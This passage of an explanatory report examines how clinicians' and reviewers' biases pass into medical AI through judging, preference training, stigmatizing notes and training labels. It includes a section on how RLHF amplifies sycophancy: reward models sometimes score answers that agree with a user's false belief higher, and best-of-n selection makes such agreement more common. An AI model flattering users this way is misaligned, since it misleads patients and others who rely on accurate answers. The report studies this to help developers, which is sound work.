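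Consistent differences between strict and lenient physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in their judgments. This figure measures how much physicians differ from one another, so it does not show that they have little bias. It would be just as low if all of them marked down the same kind of answer. Such a shared bias would be part of the 81.8% of variation that the analysis leaves unexplained, mixed with real differences between the answers.

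The study also found that missing context or ambiguous phrasing multiplied the odds of disagreement by about 2.5, while real medical uncertainty made no difference. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that filling such gaps would help physicians agree. That is probably true, but the finding could mislead a developer, because the added context could itself be biased. If it were a note that calls the patient "narcotic dependent", physicians might agree more because they had all read the same slanted description.

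A newer system learns directly from physicians' scores. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues, 2026) introduces PrecepTron, a 32-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to score answers as physicians do. It needed between two and 46 physician-scored cases per task and matched or exceeded the agreement between physicians on three of five tasks. It also reproduced the main findings of five published studies without new human scoring.

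PrecepTron makes it much cheaper to repeat a study, but the repeats are not independent. The model was trained to match scores from only 11 physicians, so it should repeat any bias they shared. Buckley and colleagues think one generous score may reflect the leniency of the physicians it learned from. They also make the useful proposal of training versions on different panels and comparing them. A version trained on generalists could then serve as a check on one trained on specialists, but comparing them would not reveal a bias common to both groups.

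Afrasyab (2026) makes the same point about AI judges in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*. The study removed the second half of the user's last message from 50 HealthBench conversations and tested whether four models noticed that information was missing. Four AI judges, one from each model's developer, rated the 200 answers. Their agreement was 0.65 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But on a sample of 50 answers, each judge's agreement with the majority view of three physicians was only 0.20 to 0.43. Afrasyab concludes that because AI judges share errors, their agreement shows that their ratings are reliable, not that they are valid.

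The same reasoning applies to the physicians. The AI judges approved between 66% and 84% of the sample, while the two independent clinicians approved 52% and 70%. Whether a judge looks too lenient therefore depends partly on which clinician it is compared with.

Physicians are still the usual standard. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of 134 studies, recommends using AI judges to complement clinical experts and calls for rigorous validation. *AI Consilium* (2026) proposes checking AI judges against physicians separately for each criterion, since a judge that is good at spotting missing facts may be bad at assessing treatment. Using physicians as the standard is sensible for most medical questions, because they know more than anyone else available, but it fails on questions where physicians make the same mistake.

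### How preference training enlarges a small bias

When reviewers compare answers instead of scoring them, their choices train a reward model, which then trains the language model. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the chance that a reviewer prefers answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), where r_A and r_B are the reward model's scores for the two answers. Suppose reviewers see pairs of answers that differ only in how skeptical they are of the patient, and choose the skeptical one 60% of the time. The reward model fits these choices best by scoring skeptical answers about 0.4 higher. Hiring more reviewers with the same preference would make the estimate of 0.4 more precise but would not bring it closer to zero.

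In the next stage, the developer trains the language model to earn a high reward without moving too far from its starting version. A number β sets the price of moving away, and a smaller β allows larger changes. Let π_ref(y | x) be the probability that the starting model gives answer y to prompt x. The best possible model under this objective gives each answer a probability

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

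The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". For two answers to the same prompt, the constant of proportionality cancels, and training multiplies the odds of the skeptical answer over the neutral one by

exp((r_skeptical − r_neutral) / β)

With a reward advantage of 0.4 and β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of a skeptical answer by e⁴, or about 55. If the starting model wrote skeptically in 10% of its answers, the trained model would do so in about 86%, and if it started at 1%, it would end at about 36%. The reviewers preferred the skeptical version only six times in ten, so the trained model can be far more one-sided than they are.

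Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk describe a similar process in raters whose judgment shifts under psychological strain. In one of their examples, a fifth of the ratings come from people under strain, who are 15 percentage points more likely to choose a certain style of answer. This raises the overall preference for that style from 50% to 53%, which gives it a reward advantage of about 0.12. At β = 0.1, that advantage would more than triple the odds of the model using that style. They present this as a hypothesis to test, and the numbers are illustrative.

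The factor of 55 also assumes idealized training, in which the reward model captures the reviewers' preferences exactly and training reaches the best possible model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyze the same kind of training in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* and point out that real systems learn from limited data and only approximate the optimum. The calculation further assumes that the answers earn equal reward in every other respect. If a skeptical answer were also less accurate, it might lose more reward for its inaccuracy than it gained for its skepticism.

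The result is very sensitive to β. An advantage of 0.4 multiplies the odds by about seven at β = 0.2 but by only 1.5 at β = 1. The scale of the rewards matters too, because, as *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) explains, doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. A developer would have to know both β and the reward scale to predict how far a preference would grow.

Shapira and colleagues tested the general mechanism on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's false belief. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of questions, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. They then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers made sycophancy more common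 on questions where the agreeing answers had scored higher on average, and less common on the others. Doubt about patients is a different behavior, but the experiment supports the idea that the direction of a reward model's bias predicts how the trained model will change.

Their analysis also shows that a majority preference for skeptical answers is not always enough to make them more common. The effect of light training depends on the average of the log-odds, so a few strong dislikes can outweigh many mild preferences. For example, a model might give ten equally common kinds of skeptical answer. Reviewers prefer nine of them to a neutral answer 60% of the time, but the tenth uses a crude insult and wins only 1% of the time. The average is then slightly negative, so light training would make skeptical answers a little less common overall. The nine milder kinds would still become more common,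 and would come to dominate under heavier training, but a developer who checked only for insults would see an improvement throughout.

### Why choices do not separate values from errors

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behavior alone does not reveal a person's goals. A developer therefore cannot work out what reviewers really want just by studying their choices and subtracting the mistakes. They describe a person as a set of goals and a "planner" that turns the goals into actions and contains all the person's errors and biases. Only the actions are visible, and for any behavior and any set of goals, some planner would produce that behavior from those goals.

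Consider a physician who prescribes a lower dose whenever a note says "narcotic dependent". At least three explanations predict exactly the same prescriptions:

| What the physician wants | How the physician errs |
|---|---|
| Equal pain relief for every patient | Underestimates pain after reading the phrase |
| Less relief for patients described this way | Makes no errors |
| More relief for patients described this way | Always picks the action that serves this goal worst |

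The third is absurd, but no number of further prescriptions would rule it out. Watching the physician in new situations doesn't help either, because the argument holds even if we know exactly how the physician would act in every situation.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do with this kind of problem, makes matters worse here. If complexity is the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation, some of the simplest explanations are useless, such as that the person wants to do exactly what they do. A sensible explanation takes longer to describe because it has to include the person's biases, and reversing the goals in it gives another explanation of about the same length. This part of the argument is less rigorous than the first, since the length of a program depends on the programming language.

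To choose between explanations, a developer has to add what the paper calls a normative assumption, which is a view about what counts as an error and can't come from observation. The Bradley–Terry model already assumes that a reviewer usually picks the better answer and sometimes slips at random, so it counts whatever the reviewer does consistently as a preference. It therefore turns the 60% preference for skeptical answers into a reward of 0.4, whether the reviewers endorse skepticism or would be embarrassed by it.

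A developer can still identify errors by making an assumption, for instance that two notes with the same medical facts call for the same dose. Different doses for such notes would then reveal an error. Most physicians would probably accept this assumption, but it comes from ethics and medicine, not from the record of prescriptions.

### Stronger models trained by weaker supervisors

A capable model might still do better than the people who train it. In 2023, researchers at OpenAI tested a version of this hope with models in place of people. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained a small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, mistakes included. They trained a much larger model on those labels and compared it with a copy trained on correct answers. Their measure was

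gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

where each term is a model's accuracy, and the ceiling is the large model trained on correct answers. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling 90%, the student has recovered half the gap.

Students nearly always outperformed their supervisors. On standard language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when supervised by a GPT-2-level model, and nearly 80% with an extra training term that reinforced its own confident predictions. In reward modeling, the task closest to learning from reviewers' preferences, students usually recovered only about 10%.

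The paper's analysis of errors is still relevant, although its models are now several generations old. Students agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, so they had copied some mistakes. Larger students copied fewer. Burns and colleagues expected copying to be worst where errors are systematic and easy to learn. They also noted that a student with unlimited data would copy its supervisor perfectly.

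They also warned that people's errors may be easier to copy than a small model's, because a large model has learned a lot about how people behave. Clinicians' doubt about patients seems likely to be one such error, since it is tied to recognizable words in the note and a general model has read many examples of one person doubting another. Trusting the student's own predictions would not help much if the student has the same bias. All nine models in *Artificial Intolerance* tended to recommend less treatment after stigmatizing notes.

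Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, studied systematic errors in supervisors that learned from data in which one group was a small minority. With enough labels, a student model trained by such a supervisor always improved on it if the minority's share was the same in both models' data. If the shares differed, the improvement shrank and could disappear, even with unlimited labels. Retraining the student on the examples it was most confident about helped.

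That could matter when one hospital's model labels another hospital's records. But the theory assumes that the labels the supervisor first learns from are correct on average. If clinicians had already taken two points off for one group, the reduced scores would count as correct, and a student that recovered the whole gap would learn the full penalty.

*Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) analyzes which of several weak supervisors a student should learn from. In its mathematical setting, the student filters out part of a supervisor's error and inherits the rest, so the most accurate supervisor is not always the best one. Two supervisors can be redundant if the student inherits the same errors from both. A language model probably inherits a penalty that depends on words in a note, since those words are in its input. By this reasoning, a second panel of clinicians with the same penalty adds little,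 and a somewhat less accurate panel without it could help more.

### Biases that reviewers recognize on reflection

The averaging formula treats b as fixed, but a reviewer's bias may depend on how the question is asked. A physician who gives a lower dose after reading "narcotic dependent" might deny, if asked directly, that the phrase should affect the dose. Many readers of the stigmatizing sickle cell note could name its offending phrases when asked later. So reviewers can share a bias in practice and still agree in principle that it is wrong.

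Armstrong and Mindermann observe that people judge one another to be irrational and often agree about it, so people must share some assumptions about what counts as an error. A developer could collect those assumptions from reviewers and use them to check the reviewers' own ratings. Giving more weight to what people say on reflection than to what they do in a hurry is itself a normative assumption, but many reviewers would accept it.

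Reflection could reduce error substantially. If it lowered the shared bias from 0.5 to 0.2, five reviewers would have an expected squared error of 0.04 + 0.20, or 0.24. Hurried reviewers could not get below 0.25, however many there were. The 0.2 is hypothetical, and reflection would help only with biases that reviewers would disown. Most professionals in the addiction stigma trial considered "substance abuse" an appropriate term, so asking them to reflect on it might change little.

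Reviewers can also accept a principle without noticing when it applies. The physicians who read redacted notes could not have corrected for racial cues they did not recognize, however firmly they believed in equal treatment. A reviewer who believes that Black and White patients differ in skin thickness can consider a model's answer carefully and still approve it when it repeats this false belief. Correcting the belief requires measuring skin, because reviewers who share it cannot provide an independent reference.

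## Finding and rewriting stigmatizing language in training text

A developer could correct the notes before a model learns from them, instead of relying on reviewers to catch biased output. The developer would define what counts as stigmatizing, have people label examples, build a detector to find more, change the passages it finds, and check what else those edits changed. Most of the research is about the detector, and much less is known about how the corrections affect a model.

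### Deciding what to look for

The simplest detector is a word list. *Understanding Stigmatizing Language Lexicons* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared four published lists, which together held 321 different terms. Only 45 terms were on more than one list, and only "unwilling", "noncompliant" and "nonadherent" were on all four. One list, taken from guidance on how to talk about diabetes, included "can" and "prevent", which would match almost any note.

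Some of the differences come from how researchers build the lists. Walker, Thorne and colleagues (2024), in *CARE-SD*, started with 18 labels such as "junkie" and six expressions of doubt such as "claimed". They used a word-similarity model and GPT-3.5 to suggest related terms and misspellings, then dropped words that mostly described illnesses or clinical situations, including "difficult", "aggressive" and "unreliable". Dropping these words made the search practical, but the search would miss a note that calls a patient "unreliable".

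A word list also cannot distinguish "insists he has stopped drinking", which casts doubt on what the patient says, from "insists on being seen by a cardiologist", which reports a demand. Beach and colleagues counted only the first kind because they were studying credibility. The labelling guide for *Characterization of Stigmatizing Language in Medical Records* (Harrigian, Zirikly and colleagues, 2023) would probably cover both, because it has a "disbelief" category for phrases like "claims to see a therapist" and a "difficult" category for phrases like "insists on being admitted". A good detector can distinguish the two meanings, but the developer still has to decide whether it should flag demands.

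### Trained detectors and new hospitals

Harrigian and colleagues built their detector by searching notes for a list of keywords, then training classifiers to categorize each match using the keyword and up to ten words on either side. Annotators labelled 5,201 matches from Johns Hopkins and 5,043 from the Boston hospital behind the MIMIC databases. Separate classifiers covered credibility (which includes both disbelieving patients and calling them "difficult"), compliance with treatment, and descriptions of the patient's behavior.

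The researchers scored each classifier by macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for each label. For the credibility labels at Johns Hopkins, always guessing a keyword's most common label scored 0.67. A simple classifier that used only the words around the keyword scored 0.60, and one that also used the keyword scored 0.69. BERT, an early language model that processes words in relation to one another, scored 0.89 after fine-tuning on the same examples. The word "insists" is a weak clue by itself, but the words after it can make the clue much stronger, as in "insists on being".

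A version of BERT pretrained on clinical notes did not do significantly better than one pretrained on general text, so a developer doesn't need to build the detector from a model already trained on hospital notes.

The classifiers did less well on notes from a hospital they had not trained on:

| Notes tested | Task | Trained at the same hospital | Trained at the other hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
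| Johns Hopkins | Credibility | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Johns Hopkins | Compliance | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Johns Hopkins | Descriptions | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Boston | Credibility | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Boston | Compliance | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| Boston | Descriptions | 0.86 | 0.81 |

Some of the errors occurred because the Johns Hopkins classifiers labeled remarks about a relative as remarks about the patient. Many of the Boston patients were in intensive care and too ill to speak, so their notes often described relatives. The classifiers also did poorly on psychiatric notes in which patients described their own behavior.

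Landi and colleagues found a larger drop. Their version of GatorTron, fine-tuned on delivery notes from New York, scored 0.96 on other delivery notes but only 0.66 on 275 excerpts from Boston discharge summaries. When they trained on the Boston excerpts and tested on the New York ones, the score fell less, from 0.80 to 0.71. They attribute the difference mainly to medical specialty, since "difficult" may describe a delivery in one note and a patient in another.

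The choice of excerpts probably contributed too. Of the 55 keywords, 13 never appeared in the New York notes, but the Boston test included five excerpts for every keyword. Nearly a quarter of the test excerpts therefore contained keywords that were absent from the detector's training data. A hospital that adopts someone else's detector should label a few hundred of its own excerpts to test it, because the published score may be far higher than the detector would achieve on its notes.

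### Prompting a language model instead

Labels are expensive, so some researchers put instructions and a few labelled examples into a prompt, a method called in-context learning. Chen and colleagues compared this with fine-tuning on Harrigian and colleagues' Boston excerpts. RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, scored an F1 of 0.93 after fine-tuning on 3,543 excerpts. Llama 3, with eight billion parameters, scored 0.90 with 32 examples in its prompt. Llama 3 caught about three percentage points more of the stigmatizing sentences, but its precision was about nine points lower.

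As a baseline for these scores, a detector that flagged every sentence would score 0.78, because 64% of the sentences were stigmatizing. Five models averaged slightly worse, at 0.75, when the prompt gave no examples and only asked whether a sentence conveyed stigma. The average rose to 0.84 when the prompt named the suspect word and listed the five kinds of negative language that Park and colleagues had identified.

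Landi and colleagues also found that naming the keyword in the prompt helps. Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, scored 0.34 when given only the excerpt and 0.78 when also given the keyword. A Llama model with one billion parameters scored 0.95 after fine-tuning, so training on the task mattered more than size.

In *Detecting stigmatizing language with large language models*, Xavier, Carrington and Lambert (2026) had Llama models with three and eight billion parameters classify 3,643 hospital notes, about half of them stigmatizing. To test how much the settings matter, they ran each model at three levels of output randomness, with and without six examples in the prompt, making 12 combinations. The most accurate combination classified 70.2% of the notes correctly. It correctly identified 94.1% of the stigmatizing notes but only 47.4% of the harmless ones. The least accurate correctly identified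 2.0% of the stigmatizing notes and 99.7% of the harmless ones.

Most of that difference came from the examples. At the lowest randomness setting, adding them raised the share of stigmatizing notes that the larger model caught from 15.2% to 94.1%, but lowered the share of harmless notes it cleared from 98.3% to 47.4%. Changing the randomness setting had much less effect. A developer who changes a prompt should therefore measure both kinds of error again, because even a small edit can greatly increase how many notes the model flags.

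None of these studies tested the leading models of late 2026, which may do much better. Chen and colleagues could not use commercial cloud models because their data agreement barred them from sharing the notes with outside companies. Many hospitals face similar limits and may have to use models that run on their own computers.

### False alarms when stigmatizing notes are rare

About half of the notes in Xavier and colleagues' test were stigmatizing, but in a real collection the share may be closer to 1%. Sensitivity is the share of stigmatizing notes that a detector flags, and specificity is the share of harmless notes that it leaves alone. If sensitivity is s, specificity is c and a fraction f of all notes are stigmatizing, the share of flags that are correct is

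precision = s·f / (s·f + (1 − c)(1 − f))

Suppose a hospital has 100,000 notes, of which 1,000 are stigmatizing, and a detector with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity. The detector correctly flags 900 notes. It also flags 5% of the other 99,000 notes, or 4,950, so only about 15% of its flags are correct. If half the notes had been stigmatizing, about 95% of its flags would have been correct.

The table applies the same calculation to other detectors.

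| Detector | Stigmatizing notes flagged | Harmless notes flagged | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% sensitivity, 95% specificity | 900 | 4,950 | 15% |
| 90% sensitivity, 99% specificity | 900 | 990 | 48% |
| Xavier and colleagues' most accurate | 941 | About 52,000 | 2% |
| Xavier and colleagues' least accurate | 20 | About 300 | 6% |

The same problem appeared when *Detecting stigmatizing language in clinical notes with large language models* tested a fine-tuned Llama 3 detector of addiction terms on real notes from Wisconsin. The detector's macro F1 was 0.98 on a sample that was half stigmatizing, but 0.76 on all 288,130 notes, of which only 0.72% were labeled stigmatizing. If it still caught about 98% of the stigmatizing notes, the lower score implies that only about a third of the notes it flagged were labeled stigmatizing.

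Some apparent false alarms may be labelling mistakes. In the main test, on notes from Boston, an addiction specialist reviewed 93 notes that the detector had flagged but the labels had not, and found stigmatizing language in ten of them.

Searching for keywords first reduces the problem, because the detector then classifies only passages with a listed word, and a much larger share of those are stigmatizing. But the search misses any stigmatizing passage, such as an unkind anecdote, that contains no listed word.

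The harm from false alarms depends on what the developer does with the flagged notes. Dropping 4,950 harmless notes from a training set of 100,000 might do little damage if they were a random sample. But if many of them describe complex illness, as in Xavier and colleagues' test, the model could be left with too few examples of the sickest patients. Automatic rewriting is riskier, because each false alarm is another chance to change a medical fact.

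Detectors can also make more errors for some groups than for others. In Chen and colleagues' comparison, recall for some racial groups differed from the typical group by up to 6.4 percentage points with fine-tuned detectors, but by less than two points with prompted ones. If a detector misses more of the stigmatizing language about one group, more of it will remain in that group's notes after the cleanup. The estimates for small groups are uncertain, since a test set of 1,000 sentences would include only about 14 stigmatizing ones about Asian patients.

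### Who labels the examples

A detector learns its annotators' judgments about what is offensive. Harrigian and colleagues used one clinician and two research assistants as annotators, Walker and colleagues used a physician assistant and a data scientist, and Landi and colleagues used three people with clinical expertise. None of these studies describes patients labelling the examples.

After two annotators agreed closely on a first batch of Boston excerpts, Harrigian and colleagues had a single annotator label the later batches. This saves labelling time, and a second annotator with the same blind spots would not have caught the resulting errors anyway.

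The annotation instructions can also cause a detector to miss demeaning language. Landi and colleagues told annotators to mark a term as neutral if it was part of a template or standard text. This keeps the detector from treating a form's wording as one clinician's opinion. But a hospital's standard form can itself contain demeaning language, and a detector trained on these labels would learn to ignore it.

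Patients could point out language that clinicians no longer notice. Chen and colleagues cite a large survey in which 10% of patients felt judged or offended by something in their records. Patients can also dispute the facts, for example by explaining that they did not "refuse" a test but could not get time off work. Landi and colleagues acknowledge that relying on clinicians' views is a limitation of their study.

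Patients' labels would not fully replace clinicians' labels, however. A patient may not know that "secondary gain" suggests faking, and may be offended by an accurate diagnosis. A developer could collect labels from both groups and keep them separate, because averaging them would hide the disagreement the developer most needs to see, such as when patients object to a phrase that clinicians consider neutral.

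*Identifying stigmatizing and positive/preferred language in obstetric clinical notes* describes a way to save labelling time by automatically searching for passages similar to known examples. This improved the detector, but such a search is likely to find more of the language that annotators already recognize. Labelling a random sample of notes as well would give them a chance to find unfamiliar stigmatizing language.

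### Deleting, down-weighting and rewriting

Once a detector has found a passage, the simplest response is to delete it. Removing only the suspect word can leave a broken sentence, and removing the whole sentence can delete medical facts. Liu and colleagues removed words on a list before training a model to predict mortality, and the results were unstable.

A developer can also leave the text unchanged and give the suspect words less weight in pretraining, by multiplying the penalty for failing to predict them by a number below 1. Suppose clinicians use "insists" and "says" equally often in the same kind of sentence. An ordinary model learns to give each word a 50% probability. A model trained with a weight of 0.1 on "insists" learns to give it a probability of 0.1 / (0.1 + 1), or about 9%.

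Down-weighting preserves the facts and makes false alarms less harmful, but it mainly affects what the model writes. A model that reads notes to predict a morphine dose would still receive "insists" as input.

Rewriting also changes the input, but the new version has to preserve everything that could affect treatment. The table shows an invented passage sentence by sentence.

| Original | Rewritten | Why the fact matters |
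|---|---|---|
| Drug abuser, shot up heroin this morning. | Injected heroin this morning. | It affects which opioid doses are safe and when withdrawal may begin. |
| Insists he has stopped drinking but smells of alcohol. | Reports that he has stopped drinking. Smells of alcohol. | Recent drinking can make sedatives dangerous. |
| Refused the CT scan. | Declined the CT scan. | It explains why there is no result. |
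| Noncompliant with his blood thinner, missed 4 of 7 doses. | Missed 4 of 7 doses of his blood thinner. | Missed doses raise the risk of a clot. |
| Demanding hydromorphone. | Asks for hydromorphone. | He may still be in pain, or may know which drug works for him. |

The rewritten version still gives readers reason to doubt that the patient has stopped drinking. That is appropriate, because the doubt is now based on an observation instead of the clinician's choice of verb.

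A rewrite can also add information by mistake. Replacing "drug abuser" with the more respectful "patient with opioid use disorder" adds a diagnosis that the original does not contain. In their comparison of word lists, Zhou and colleagues suggest replacing "nonadherent" with specifics such as the number of days on which the patient took the medicine. This is good advice for a clinician writing a note, but an old note that says only "noncompliant" does not contain the number, and a language model rewriting it might invent one.

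Some recommended replacements change the meaning. *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025) includes guidance to write "She is not tolerating oxygen" instead of "She is refusing to wear oxygen". A patient who cannot tolerate a mask may need a different one, while a patient who has decided against oxygen may need to discuss the risks. If the original note records a decision, "declines to wear oxygen" is more accurate.

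To check rewritten notes, a developer could extract the drugs, doses, dates, refusals and test results from both versions and compare them, with a clinician reading a sample. Rerunning the detector is not enough. Harrigian and colleagues' labelling guide lists "mother declines vaccines" as an example of negative language about compliance, so a detector trained on it might still flag "Declined the CT scan". A developer who kept rewriting until the detector flagged nothing could remove the refusal.

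The last step is to test whether a model trained on the corrected text makes better treatment decisions. The detection studies by Harrigian, Chen, Xavier, Landi and their colleagues did not test this. Huang and colleagues found that having models rewrite their own input helped less than having them reason for longer, so developers should not assume that removing stigmatizing language from notes will lead to better treatment decisions.

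### What clean wording leaves in place

Rewriting cannot add what the clinician never observed or wrote down. If nurses miss redness on darker skin, the notes contain no stigmatizing phrase for a detector to find, and a model may treat the absence of "reddened" as a sign of healthy skin. Less obvious racial cues also remain after a developer deletes the obvious ones.

Rewriting also leaves past treatment decisions unchanged. Suppose clinicians gave 100 patients described as "narcotic dependent" 3 mg too little morphine, and gave 300 similar patients the right dose. A model trained on the original notes learns to subtract 3 mg when the phrase appears. If the developer removes the phrase and nothing else in the notes distinguishes the 100 patients, the model learns the average dose, which is 0.75 mg too low for all 400.

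This is fairer to the 100 patients, but the total shortfall is still 300 mg, and the model now undertreats 300 patients whom clinicians had treated correctly. If other details in the notes still identify the 100, such as frequent visits or a particular clinic, the model can keep subtracting nearly 3 mg from their doses. An audit for stigmatizing language would find nothing wrong in either case.

*Documentation of Stigmatizing Language in Electronic Health Records and Birth Outcomes* acknowledges that removing stigmatizing language may not fully remove the underlying bias, but still considers its removal an essential step. That is reasonable for notes that clinicians and patients will read, but for a model trained on recorded doses, correcting the doses matters more.

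### Better notes at the source

Hospitals can also try to keep stigmatizing language out of new notes. Templates are a good place to start, because one change affects every note that later uses the template. Gogia and colleagues describe a pilot in New York's public hospitals that replaces "substance abuse" with "substance misuse" in common note templates and screening forms, but they do not report its effect. "Misuse" is a compromise, since some guidance prefers "use".

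Letting patients read their notes may also change how clinicians write. Meier-Diedrich, Blease and colleagues (2025), in *Changes in Documentation After Implementing Open Notes in Mental Health Care*, studied three psychiatric outpatient clinics in Germany that introduced a patient portal. They compared 453 notes from before the portal with 423 from after. Ten clinicians wrote the notes, which covered the same 97 patients in both periods. Two raters scored the language from 1 (not present) to 3 (present).

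The average score for stigmatizing language fell from 1.32 to 1.10, and the score for demeaning language fell from 1.60 to 1.21. Appreciative language hardly changed. In interviews, clinicians said they recorded mostly the same information but explained more and used less jargon, which took extra time.

The study had no comparison group. A more important problem for anyone who wants cleaner training data is that the earlier notes came from the clinics' internal records and the later ones from the portal. Clinicians could copy a note into the portal unchanged or adapt it for the patient first, so some of the improvement may exist only in the patient's version. A model trained on the hospital's records would still learn from the internal version.

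Guidelines and training are easier to introduce, but there is less evidence that they change what clinicians write. Vanka and colleagues developed ten guidelines from focus groups with 27 people, including eight patients, but did not test whether the guidelines affected notes. In *When Words Shape Care* (2026), Konnayil, Varanasi and colleagues tested a one-hour workshop for first-year medical students at Stony Brook University in New York. Half the class of 138 chose to attend, and afterwards they were significantly better at identifying biased language, including the word "claims", in sample cases.

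The study had no control group, and the cases before and after the workshop were different, so some of the improvement could reflect practice or easier questions. The students had only just begun to write notes, and the researchers did not follow them into clinical work, where they will read and copy from notes by senior colleagues who never took the workshop.

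## Changing what the model is trained to match

Rewriting a note doesn't change the recorded dose, so a developer whose model learns to predict doses has to correct the doses or train the model to predict something else. The same applies to ratings and edits already collected from biased reviewers.

### Predicting illness instead of cost

Sometimes the record already contains a better training target. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined commercial software that health systems used to pick patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The software, which did not use race as an input, predicted each patient's costs for the coming year on the assumption that sicker patients cost more.

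The researchers compared the software's scores with the health of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The scores predicted cost about equally well for both groups. But at the score that automatically qualified a patient for the program, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than care for White patients with the same number of conditions, which the researchers attribute to barriers to care, mistrust and bias. Cost could therefore be a biased measure of illness even if all the cost figures were correct.

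The researchers then trained three new models in the same way, changing only the label.

| What the model predicts | Black patients among the 3% at highest risk | Share of all costs in that 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in that 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

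Training the model to predict chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group. But this group accounted for less of the hospital's spending, which matters if the program's purpose is to save money. The manufacturer repeated the main analysis on about 3.7 million patients, then tried a label that combined health with cost. The new label reduced the number of extra chronic conditions among Black patients at equal scores by 84%, from 48,772 to 7,758.

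The study also tested human oversight. Doctors saw the scores alongside information from the patients' records and helped decide whom to enroll. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled. Picking at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and picking those with the worst predicted health would have given 26.9%. Administrative rules also affected enrollment, but the doctors evidently corrected much less of the bias than a different label could have.

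Changing the label takes little work when the hospital already holds the data. A developer can compare labels before building the full model. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* proposes a measure for making this comparison. The measure differed significantly between high-risk Black and White patients when the label was cost, but not when it was chronic conditions.

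However, the new label can also be biased. A count of chronic conditions misses undiagnosed ones. Instruments can be biased too. *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* gives the example of pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen through the skin and are more accurate for some racial groups than others.

### Training on patients' reports of pain

No instrument measures pain, but a model can be trained on patients' own reports of it. Radiologists usually grade knee arthritis from an X-ray, using a scale that researchers developed decades ago in White British populations. Black patients report more pain than other patients with the same grade. The extra pain may come from outside the knee, for instance from stress, or the grade may miss something inside the knee.

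In 2021, a research team trained a neural network to predict each patient's own pain score, rather than the radiologist's grade, from a knee X-ray. The team trained it on 25,049 observations of knees from 2,877 American patients and tested it on another 1,295 patients. In the test group, Black patients' pain scores averaged 10.6 points worse than other patients' on a standard questionnaire. Adjusting for the radiologists' grade reduced the gap to 9.7 points, and adjusting for the network's prediction reduced it to 6.1. The grade therefore accounted for 9% of the gap, and the network's prediction for 43% (95% confidence interval 33% to 56%).

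The network also predicted pain better than the grade did within racial groups. This is evidence that it did not simply infer patients' race from the X-rays and predict more pain for Black patients, which would have shrunk the gap without finding anything wrong in the knee. The team tested this more directly by retraining the network without any Black patients, so it could not have learned from them that Black patients report more pain. The retrained network still accounted for 2.3 times as much of the gap as the grade did, compared with an average of 4.9 times for networks trained on equally large but diverse groups.

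If surgeons used the network's measure of severity, the share of Black patients' knees that might qualify for replacement would rise from 11% to 22%. Nobody has tested whether those patients would benefit from the operation. The network explained only 16% of the variation in pain, compared with 10% for the grade. The team could not tell which features of the X-ray it used.

This remedy requires reports directly from patients. The knee scores came from a research questionnaire, whereas a hospital note often contains only the clinician's version, such as "insists that his pain is 'still a 10'". A hospital could have patients enter their scores on a tablet, which would take some staff time. But people use pain scales differently, and a patient who expects disbelief may exaggerate or give up and report less. A developer who wants treatment recommendations would also need a rule for converting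 pain scores into doses.

### Outcomes that exist only for some patients

A developer who trains a model to match test results instead of clinicians' judgements faces the selective labels problem, in which results exist only for patients whom a clinician chose to test. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer, 2026) shows that leaving out the untested patients can make the model rank patients backwards.

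Their example is heart disease, which shows up on an electrocardiogram (ECG, a tracing of the heart's electrical activity) in some patients but not others. Doctors confirm the disease with an invasive test of the heart's arteries. A patient with a normal ECG usually gets that test only if something else worries the doctor, such as symptoms or a blood result.

Suppose 2,000 patients have normal ECGs and 100 of them have the disease. Based on symptoms, doctors test 90 of these 100 but only 95 of the 1,900 without the disease. Another 1,000 patients have abnormal ECGs, of whom 250 have the disease, and doctors test 90% of them whether or not they have it.

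| | Disease among tested patients | Disease among untested patients |
|---|---|---|
| Normal ECG | 49% | 0.6% |
| Abnormal ECG | 25% | 25% |

A model given only the ECG and trained on tested patients will rate a normal ECG as more dangerous than an abnormal one, when the opposite is true among untested patients.

Schubert and colleagues found a similar reversal in real data. They fine-tuned three ECG models on emergency patients who had had the invasive test, to predict which would receive a stent or bypass. The models' AUC was between 0.74 and 0.77 on such patients. For untested patients, the researchers had to use major cardiac events in the next 30 days as the outcome instead, and the AUC was between 0.38 and 0.48, which is worse than guessing.

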